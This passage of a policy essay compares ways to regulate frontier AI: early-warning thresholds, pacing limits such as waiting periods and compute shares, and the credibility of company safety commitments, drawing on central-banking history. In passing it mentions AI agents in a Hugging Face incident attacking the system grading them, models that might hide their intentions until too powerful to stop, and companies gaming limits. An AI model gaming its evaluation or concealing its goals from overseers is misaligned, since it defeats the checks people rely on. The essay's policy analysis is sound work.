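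How far below the danger level should the warning be? A model may pass it just after a test, so the lag includes the wait for the next test as well as the time needed to install the safeguard. If the company tests every *k* months, the safeguard takes *L* months and capability doubles every *d* months, the warning level should be no higher than

danger level / 2^((*k* + *L*)/*d*)

If tests run every three months, a safeguard takes another three months to put in place, and capability doubles every 3.6 months, the warning threshold must be no higher than 31% of the danger level. If capability doubles every seven months, the threshold can be 55%. At the faster pace, monthly tests would raise the threshold from 31% to 46%, so frequent testing helps avoid false alarms as well as late warnings.

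Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a safety margin. It measured progress in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The company would test its models after every fourfold increase, and it designed the tests to give a warning when a model was still a factor of six below the danger level. In the worst case, a model would pass the warning level immediately after a test, and its effective compute would increase fourfold before the next one, leaving it a factor of 1.5 below the danger level. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the model would cover that remaining distance in about two months.

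Such a margin works only if capability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute. A new training method, such as the reinforcement learning behind the first reasoning models, could move a model from below the warning level to above the danger level between two tests. The Frontier Model Forum suggests watching other indicators during training, including general benchmarks and how well the model predicts scientific and technical text. These take few resources to measure, so developers can check them often, and they can show which models need a closer look.

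A developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs a wider safety margin, because it can't add a filter to copies that other people already have. A developer that offers the model only through its own servers can tighten the safeguards the same day it finds a problem.

False alarms matter less at a warning level than at a danger level, since the usual response to a warning is more testing and preparation. A company can therefore set the warning level quite low. The main drawback is that staff may stop taking warnings seriously if every new model triggers one.

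The table compares the triggers by what they use, how much notice they give, and which mistake they are more likely to produce.

| Trigger | Input | Lead time | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption | Planned or actual training compute above 10^25 | Months, starting before the main training run | Too early for weak models that used a lot of compute; too late for strong models that used little |
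| EU designation | The Commission's judgement of capability or impact | Little or none, if the model is already on sale | Too late |
| Timelines under the EU code | The company's own forecast | Months to years | Too late, if companies underestimate progress |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Compute above 10^26 and, for the main duties, revenue above $500 million | Months for the safety framework; none for the report on a new model | Too late for efficient models and for companies with low revenue |
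| Company threshold that requires proof of danger | Results of capability tests | Days to weeks before release | Too late |
| Company threshold that applies unless danger is ruled out | The same tests, with their uncertainty | Days to weeks before release | Too early |
| Early-warning level | Weaker test results and indicators from training | Months, if progress stays near the expected pace | Too early if set low; too late if progress jumps |

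## Limits on the speed of AI development

An early-warning level fails if capability jumps past it before anyone can respond. To reduce this risk, companies and regulators can test more often, respond faster, or slow AI development itself. Slower development means capability changes less during the policy lag, so a regulator who relies on test results has less to predict.

Halving the speed of progress helps as much as halving the response time. In the earlier example of an 18-month response to a danger at 320 hours, doubling times of 3.6 and seven months required triggers of 10 and 54 hours, which differ by a factor of more than five. If a limit halves the speed in both cases, the triggers become 57 and 131 hours, which differ by a factor of 2.3. The regulator still doesn't know the underlying speed, but a wrong guess causes a smaller error in the trigger.

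A limit that capped the speed would help even more. If companies were limited to one doubling a year, the regulator would know the maximum growth rate from its own rule and could set the trigger at 113 hours. This works only if companies obey the rule, including with unreleased models.

### Interest rates and on-off switches

A fixed threshold either allows a training run or forbids it, so a small error in placing the threshold could determine whether a model gets built. If a law banned training runs above 10^27 operations, for example, a company could go ahead with a run of 9 × 10^26 but not with one of 1.1 × 10^27. A small error in setting interest rates has a milder effect. If a central bank raises its rate by a quarter of a point when it should have raised it by half a point, borrowing is slightly too cheap until the next meeting.

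An AI agency could work in a similar way if it could change a limit often and by small amounts. Suppose it wants an index of capability to rise by no more than 10 points a year, and lets companies spend 10% of their computing power on making models more capable. If the index rises by 14 points, the agency can cut the share to 8% and measure again. It doesn't need to know in advance how much progress each percentage point buys. (These numbers are invented.)

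But research done this quarter may not appear in a finished model for months, so the first measurements after a cut mostly reflect earlier work. An agency that kept cutting until the index slowed would probably cut too far. Like Svensson's central bank, it would have to estimate the effects still to come, but it would not have decades of past changes to learn from.

A central bank can also stimulate the economy, whereas a limit on AI development can only slow companies down. Central banks target a rate of change, so a bank that keeps inflation at 2% a year indefinitely has succeeded. The danger from AI depends on the level of capability, and a speed limit only delays reaching a given level. From 27 hours, the best public models would reach 320 hours in about 13 months at one doubling every 3.6 months, or in about three and a half years at one doubling a year. The delay is useful only if people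 use it to build defences or decide what should happen at 320 hours.

Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* divides the options into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. An input limit restricts the resources for development, such as computing power. A safety gate holds back stronger models until safety work has reached a certain point. A speed limit restricts how quickly one advance can lead to the next. A tax on computing power used for research might be the closest equivalent to an interest rate, since companies could still do as much research as they were willing to pay for.

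### Common limits on pretraining loss

Along with OpenAI's loss figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a proposal for "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan explains that each company could promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hopes the field will agree on such limits, and that METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks loss is a natural basis for them.

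A limit on pretraining loss would act as a safety gate, because developers can measure loss during training and could stop before finishing a more capable model. But they would have to decide where to set the limit. Suppose they chose 0.74, slightly below GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761. OpenAI would take nearly a year to reach it at its pace before February 2026, but only about seven weeks at the faster pace that Cotra and Denain found afterwards. A limit meant to allow a year for better monitoring could therefore take effect before anyone had agreed on the milestone. OpenAI also has an unreleased model with a lower loss than Astra's, so a limit based on public models might already be out of date.

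Larsen and colleagues list three difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Companies' losses are hard to compare, a given loss does not correspond to any test result that calls for action, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Larsen and colleagues think a shared set of test text would solve the first problem fairly easily. The other two mainly make it hard to decide when to slow down, and they are not very concerned about these because they think companies should slow down now. This argument will not persuade a government that wants to act only when models become dangerous at, for example, hacking.

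Pachocki also accepts that loss doesn't measure progress made after pretraining, such as the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Lorica reports a further concern from Anthropic that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own problems with *alignment* (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend). Nobody has shown that reinforcement learning led the agents in the Hugging Face incident to attack the system grading them. If it did, a limit on loss could push companies toward the riskier stage of training.

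Larsen and colleagues reply that this makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful, since developers could add limits on later training once they had a working standard. But they also think it plausible that later training could already turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then help build even smarter ones without crossing the loss limit. A limit on loss is therefore useful mainly alongside other limits.

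### Shares of computing power

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded for the AI Futures Project with four options in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest is a temporary pause, which they see as a stopgap. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to run models for customers.

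Another option is an input limit. Each company would have to use at least, say, 70% of its computing power to run models for outside users and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including work on more capable models. Auditors inside the companies would check the shares. Instead of judging what counts as safety research, they would check that the company published nearly all the code and results from the 25%. A company that used that share for capability research would then be giving the results to its competitors.

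The government would measure capability with a combined index such as Epoch AI's, ideally including some private tests, and adjust the shares in response. This is the proposal most like monetary policy. The initial figures of 70% and 25% are guesses, but the agency can correct them as it learns.

A limit on the speed of AI development still needs a definition of capability research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) seeks one that companies can't escape by relabelling their work and that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. Counting everything a company does would meet both conditions, but would leave no computing power for safety research or customers. The paper's narrower definition deliberately counts some harmless work, because Westover and Sheffield consider it worse to miss research that speeds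 up AI. They also treat activities that use little computing power as unimportant. This seems reasonable as long as new ideas need large experiments before they are useful, but it would let through a discovery that was useful without them.

A more ambitious option is to limit the risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company was creating, and the government might require it to stay below, for example, a 1% existential risk per month, or about 11% over a year. Lifland and colleagues think a well-run version would be ideal. Companies would have a reason to agree on safer methods, even ones ten times less efficient, and could move faster when they had strong evidence of safety. But the limit would depend entirely on forecasts of harm, which have the weakest track record. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that subjective assessments also make the system more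 vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

### Waiting periods

*Recursive self-improvement* means using AI models to build better AI models, which can then do the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal speed limit to keep this process under human control. AI companies already use models for some of their research, such as writing code to filter training data. The fear is that a model could soon build its successor without human involvement or understanding.

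Under Amodei's proposal, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The AI Futures Project had already suggested a wait of perhaps nine months.

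A waiting period starts when training ends, which is observable. Applying it requires judging whether the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, but not predicting when it will become dangerous.

A two-week delay in using a new model makes little difference to a company's research, because the company can carry on with its previous model. At METR's latest doubling time, a model finished 14 days ago would have a time horizon only about 8% shorter than one finished today. The difference would be 32% after 60 days, 43% after 90 days and more than 80% after nine months.

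Researchers have simulated how much each waiting period would delay later milestones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much later AI would be able to fully automate AI research and do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

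| Waiting period | Automated AI research (Lifland) | Automated white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | – |

The delays can be longer than the waiting period because the company has to wait again after each new model. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is high.

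Amodei wrote in September that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposal would not gain that much time. In their simulation, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. The required wait is probably longer, because the delay gained per day of waiting falls as the wait lengthens, from 2.6 days for a 14-day wait to 2.1 days for a 60-day wait.

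A waiting period also gives people time to test the model before it influences its successors. Anthropic's 14 days are enough for about one round of METR's outside testing. A wait of 60 to 90 days would also leave time to investigate a strange result and perhaps fix its cause. For a regulator who prefers to act on observations, time for testing may be a better reason for the rule than the delay, and it doesn't depend on a simulation.

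Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The company keeps doing research in the meantime. But it also used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, benefits that an estimate of the delay doesn't include.

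### What each limit has to assume

Amodei also proposes a safety gate, under which the government would block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but thinks limits on research computing are more promising, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent disputes over what to block. An auditor can measure computing power without having to judge whether a model is safe.

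The table compares how much each proposal depends on forecasts.

| Proposal | What it limits | What it reacts to | How people would adjust it | Assumption about future speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common limits on loss | How far pretraining can go | Measured loss and a safety milestone | Move to the next limit when developers reach the milestone | Needed to choose where each limit goes |
| Shares of computing power | Capability research | Measured capability | Raise or lower the shares | Needed for the first shares, less so later |
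| Waiting period | Use of new models in AI research | The end of training | Lengthen or shorten the wait | Not needed to apply it, but needed to choose a length that buys a given delay |
| Capability thresholds | Training and use of strong models | Test results and evidence of safety | Change the thresholds or the required safeguards | Needed if safeguards take time to build |
| Limit on monthly risk | Danger created by each company | A forecast of harm | Change the permitted risk | Needed for every assessment |

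Of these limits, a waiting period depends least on forecasting and a limit on monthly risk depends most. Loss can be measured precisely, but choosing a limit on it requires forecasting how fast loss will fall and what models will be able to do at that level. Setting shares of computing power also starts with a guess, but that guess is easier to correct.

The decision to start pacing still involves a forecast. Amodei acknowledges that AI can't yet build its successors by itself, but wants limits because it may soon be able to. Some observed evidence supports this forecast. The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. According to the newsletter Noahpinion, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement on one open problem in AI safety, while two human researchers given similar time achieved 23%. But the newsletter adds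 that such data do not show when AI research will be fully automated.

### Gaming and stockpiling

A company that faces a limit on one number has a reason to make that number look better without making its models less capable. Economists call this *Goodhart's law*, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in the 1970s while discussing British monetary policy. It applies to every limit in the table. For example, a company could train a model so that its loss understated its ability, or describe capability research as product development.

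Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, and try to elicit any abilities the company has hidden. They expect auditors to catch the worst cases, and the standard to improve as problems appear. Innocent changes are harder to deal with, because auditors may not be able to tell them from cheating. For example, a company might change how its models divide text into tokens, or train them to do something other than predict the next token. Using several measures would help, because a company would have to distort all of them consistently.

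Companies may also keep finding better training methods while a limit stops them from using them. If they apply these methods all at once when the limit ends, capability could jump. Suppose time horizons would normally double every 3.6 months, but a limit holds them still for a year while methods improve at half the usual speed. When the limit ends, time horizons could quickly rise about threefold. This would be especially bad for a regulator who relies on observed capabilities, because a model could go from harmless to dangerous between two tests. Someone could also steal or leak the unused methods.

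Larsen and colleagues accept this objection but point out that nearly every way of slowing AI has a similar effect. When a limit on research computing ends, companies could switch that computing power back to research. When a waiting period ends, a stronger model is already there. The limit still delays progress, so it does harm overall only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the delay does good. Regulators could avoid most of the burst by loosening the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on new pretraining methods, so that fewer unused ones accumulated. That would address the cause of the burst, but inspectors would have to monitor research as well as finished models.

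### Rivals abroad

Chinese companies might not slow down when American ones do. Amodei opposes a full pause partly for this reason. He says authoritarian states "must not" be allowed to build powerful AI first, and estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If Chinese developers did not slow down, Gould and Bostock's 126-day delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for would probably use up all of it.

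Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead over China is large enough for reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to slow China, such as controls on chip exports. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies, which learn from the outputs of American models and may steal American methods, would have less to copy. A short American slowdown is therefore less risky than it would be if China kept its current pace, but nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on copying.

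A long slowdown is harder to defend without an international agreement. Lifland thinks reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would need an agreement with China. Anthropic has also suggested an international mechanism for slowing or pausing development. According to Scientific American, the company thinks the leading developers would all have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Inspectors can check a waiting period only if they can see how a company uses its unreleased models, and governments would be reluctant to give a rival country that access.

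### Too little, or unnecessary

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that AI will get beyond human control after six more generations of models. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the waits would delay this by only 84 days. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its competitors do, and he would prefer that Anthropic abandon the project.

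Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 85 helps little and the driver should stop. The comparison challenges the main argument for pacing, because a slower car is safer only if the driver can see the edge in time to brake. Hacking ability has developed in visible stages, so slower progress gives regulators more time to respond to it. But if an AI system could hide its intentions until it was too powerful to stop, slower progress might not give regulators any warning.

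Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, however, told Scientific American that he thinks Amodei wants to continue at full speed. Lifland, whose goal is closer to Häggström's, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. But he is less dismissive than Häggström of the 14-day wait, which he considers useful practice for a longer pause.

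Other people see no good reason to slow down. When Amodei called for pacing in September, the heads of several large AI companies agreed within hours, but Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia did not, according to Parekh. President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. A more moderate sceptic can argue that limits meant to prevent something that may not happen would delay useful research, including the medical advances that drew Amodei to AI.

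This objection is stronger against some limits than others. During a waiting period, a company can still sell its new model and use it for safety work, so a needless wait does fairly little harm. A pause, or a rule that restricts capability research to 5% of computing power, would do much more harm if the danger turned out to be small. Someone who thinks the danger is unlikely could therefore reasonably accept a 60-day wait but reject a pause.

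## Whether a promised response is believed and carried out

A company that accepts a 60-day wait today may change its mind once it has a finished model and a rival is about to release one. Any threshold or speed limit has this weakness, because people make the promise before they have to keep it, and keeping it may be much harder by then. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in connection with inflation.

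### Why a government breaks a sensible promise

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody live there, so it announces that it won't build dams. But once people have built houses there, protecting them is the better choice. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and army engineers then build the dams. The government gets the outcome it wanted to avoid, although it chose the best available action at every point.

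This problem is called *time inconsistency*. The plan that is best today is no longer best when it is time to carry it out, and people who foresee the change discount the promise. Friedman wanted fixed rules because central bankers know too little about the effects of their policies, but Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules holds even if central bankers know everything about those effects.

Barro and Gordon (1983) built the standard inflation example in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*. Unemployment falls below its sustainable rate only when inflation is higher than people expected, because they agreed their wages beforehand. Suppose the sustainable rate is 5% and each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point:

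unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation)

The central bank wants zero inflation and 3% unemployment, so it tries to minimise

loss = inflation² + (unemployment − 3)²

If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the bank does best by breaking it and choosing 1%. If they expect 1%, the bank would choose 1.5%. People who understand this will expect 2%, the only expectation the bank would choose to fulfil.

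| Expected inflation | What the bank does | Inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Keeps its promise | 0% | 5% | 4 |
| 0% | Breaks its promise | 1% | 4% | 2 |
| 2% | Does what people expect | 2% | 5% | 8 |
| 2% | Delivers zero anyway | 0% | 7% | 16 |

A bank that is free to choose ends up with a loss of 8, but committing in advance would have reduced the loss to 4. Zero inflation adds no unemployment if people believe the promise, but the last row shows that it adds two points if they don't.

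American history loosely fits this. After a decade of broken promises, the Fed brought inflation down from over 13% in 1980 to about 3% in 1983, and unemployment reached 10.8%. Between June 2022 and June 2024, consumer price inflation fell from 9.1% to 3%, while unemployment rose only from 3.6% to 4.1%. Many economists partly credit the Fed's credibility, though supply shortages were also ending.

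In this model, the bank is tempted to break its promise only because it wants unemployment below the sustainable rate. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, argued in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that real central bankers could simply stop aiming for unemployment that low. It would be harder for an AI company to stop seeking revenue.

### When the promise contains a bad forecast

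*Forward guidance* is a central bank's announcement about its future interest rates. If people believe that rates will stay low, long-term borrowing gets cheaper immediately, which is useful when the bank's own rate is already near zero. But the bank has to guess what the economy will need later.

In November 2020 the Reserve Bank of Australia cut its interest rate to 0.1% and said it did not expect to raise it for at least three years. It later gave 2024 as the earliest likely date. The guidance depended on inflation staying low, but many borrowers remembered only the date. Inflation rose much sooner than the bank had forecast, and the bank began raising rates in May 2022. That November its governor, Philip Lowe, apologised to people who had taken out loans based on the guidance.

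The Fed kept to its guidance for longer in 2021, which probably made inflation higher. So a central bank whose forecast fails has to choose between a bad policy and a loss of trust, and the more people relied on the promise, the worse that choice is. The Australian case also shows that attaching a condition to a promise does little good if people don't notice it.

### A promise that falls due at a bad moment

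A promise to restrict an AI model once it shows a dangerous capability is especially hard to keep because the same capability often makes the model valuable. For example, the ability to do the work of a research team makes a model risky and also makes its developer want to use it, especially since rivals are probably close behind.

A government regulating AI could face the flood plain problem too. Suppose it announces that it will block models that lack strong safeguards. If companies expect it to relent once millions of people depend on a product, they have less reason to build the safeguards, and the government then has to choose between allowing an unsafe model and imposing an unpopular ban.

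Anthropic's safety policy is the best-documented test of such a promise. The first version, from September 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection.

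Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its safety policy, some of them awkwardly timed. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, a change it called minor. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later the third version of the policy replaced this threshold with a higher one and dropped the implied promise to pause. (Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although its policy did not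 require one.)

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons for the rewrite. Its tests of biological risk were still inconclusive, as they had been for Claude Opus 4. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer pauses, the least careful ones set the pace of AI development.

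Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens once he heard them, so the phrase describes Kydland and Prescott's remedy well.

Anthropic learned things after 2023, particularly about how unclear its tests would be, and changing a plan in response to new facts is not time inconsistency. But it could have foreseen that rivals would keep developing AI, and the first policy's emergency exception suggests that it had considered reckless rivals. New facts and time inconsistency probably each explain part of the change.

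Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, because a pause would have required sacrifice and so been a convincing signal that the danger was real. They came to view the rewrite more favourably because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any AI company's safety promises.

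The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon build one, or strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk. It expects that it often won't have enough information to tell. In a close race among secretive companies, neither condition is likely to hold.

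Other companies had already made their promises conditional. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk will not rise much. When several companies have clauses like this, one company that drops its safeguards can free all the others to relax theirs. If each of five companies independently has a 90% chance of keeping its safeguards, the chance that all five do is 59%.

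In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the new, higher threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. So it acted on a forecast, but under the February policy the main consequences were more security research, fuller records of its AI development and outside review, with no automatic pause. This fits Williams and Freund's point about incentives, since a company can more readily declare that it has met a threshold when doing so requires less of it, but Anthropic's models had also improved a great deal since February.

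### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
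- a separate internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it acknowledges that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that companies can still decide how much oversight they get.

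None of these four layers requires a company to hold back a model, however capable. The accord therefore avoids time inconsistency mostly because it promises very little that would be painful to carry out. Its best feature is the outside auditor, because a company would find it harder to break its other promises quietly if auditors could publish their findings.

The signatories disagree about what comes next. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. If legislators share Sacks's view, a promise that places little burden on companies could delay a more burdensome law.

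### Warnings that do not come true

People can also stop believing the warnings. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse so far. Sceptics still bring up the episode when a company describes a new model as dangerous.

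Weather forecasters have worried about this "cry wolf" effect for decades. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in areas with different histories of false alarms. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed an estimated 12% to 29% more people. This estimate is based on actual deaths rather than survey answers, but the study does not show what individual people believed or did, so other differences between the areas could explain part of the effect.

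Studies of individuals often find that false alarms have much less effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but respondents thought the warnings were more accurate. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) had found that it did, so the question remains open.

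Evacuating for a hurricane is much more burdensome than sheltering from a tornado. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) studied South Carolina residents who received two evacuation orders in 1996 for hurricanes that both came ashore in North Carolina. They report that the first false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) suggests that forecasters can limit the damage from false alarms by stating probabilities. In its experiment, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice. They followed it more often, and made better decisions, when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

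These findings are mildly reassuring for people who issue AI warnings, and the last one supports giving a probability instead of announcing that a model is dangerous. But weather is a weak comparison. People in tornado country know that tornadoes are real, and they learn within an hour whether a warning was right. People may never know for sure whether an AI warning was right, especially if it led someone to fix the problem. A family also loses very little by sheltering needlessly, while a legislator who supports a needless restriction faces companies that have money at stake and a reason to remind everyone of the mistake.

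Some loss of trust is also reasonable. Take the earlier forecaster, whose warnings are right 31% of the time, and suppose legislators think it equally likely that the warnings are right only 10% of the time, as random ones would be. They would give the first warning about a 20% chance of being right. The chance of five false alarms in a row is 16% if the forecaster is right 31% of the time, and 59% if the warnings are no better than random. After five false alarms, legislators should therefore put the chance that the forecaster is better than random at 21%, and the chance that the next warning is right at about 14%.

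That is still well above the 5% threshold for acting when a missed danger does 19 times as much harm as a needless restriction. But it is now below the 17% threshold that applied when the regulator could wait and learn more. Five honest mistakes could change the decision even if everyone acts rationally, so forecasters should save their strongest warnings for cases where a delay would do a lot of harm.

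### Ways to make a promise hold

A promise is more believable when it is hard to break, but each way of making it more binding leaves less freedom to respond to new facts.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Rule written in advance | Rewriting the terms when they start to hurt | The rule can be out of date when it applies |
| Automatic trigger | Refusing to act once the threshold is met | The response follows even if the measurement is wrong |
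| Independent verification | Hiding results, or falsely blaming rivals | Little, though reviews take time and may expose secrets |
| Escape clause | Having to follow the rule into a disaster | Almost none, but it weakens the promise |

A company's own policy is a weak form of advance rule, because the company can amend it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them. Even under California's SB 53, a large developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A statute is harder to change. It also binds rivals, and this answers Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone. But legislatures also postpone their rules, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk AI.

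American banking law has tested automatic triggers for decades. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators often let failing lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the eventual losses grew. A 1991 law therefore set fixed responses to declines in a bank's capital, which protects depositors from the bank's losses. When capital falls to 2% of a bank's assets, regulators have 90 days to take the bank over or document why another course would be better.

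The law made delay harder, but a bank's capital often falls only after the bank is in serious trouble. In *Bank Regulation* (2011), the US Government Accountability Office found that every bank that went through this process for lack of capital and failed in the financial crisis caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. An AI trigger based on observed capability could also come too late.

Independent verification is the remedy that requires the least sacrifice. Anthropic's conditional promises would mean more if outsiders could establish what its rivals were doing. Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a Risk Report, its regular public account of the dangers, covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out a lot. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust,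 which elects a majority of the board, has also been able to request a review. In October, *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* (Linford, 2026) reported that six METR researchers had received employee-level access and that Anthropic could make redactions but could not otherwise veto publication. These reviewers can make a broken promise more embarrassing, but they cannot stop a release.

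A promise with escape clauses may be more believable than one without, because everyone knows that the maker of an unconditional promise will abandon it in an emergency. In August 2013, the Bank of England promised not to raise interest rates until unemployment fell to 7%, which it expected to take about three years. It listed three exceptions, such as a forecast of inflation well above target. Reaching 7% would allow a rise but not require one. Unemployment was almost there within six months, far sooner than forecast, but the Bank could still keep rates low without breaking its promise. It did have to replace the guidance, which no longer gave much indication of future rates.

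Anthropic's old exception was less successful because it was in a footnote. Many people thought the promise to pause was unconditional, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them. A good escape clause should be prominent and should place some burden on whoever uses it. For example, a law could impose an automatic 30-day hold on any model that crossed a threshold, and let an agency end the hold early only if it published its reasons. The agency could still correct a false alarm within days, and such a short hold would do little enough harm that companies would probably expect the government to enforce it.

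## Who answers for a wrong forecast

If an agency holds back a model because of a forecast and the danger never appears, the hold may have prevented the harm or the forecast may have been wrong. The company that lost money will want to know which. Central banks have to explain their forecasts in public several times a year, and an AI regulator could adopt part of that practice.

### How central banks explain their misses

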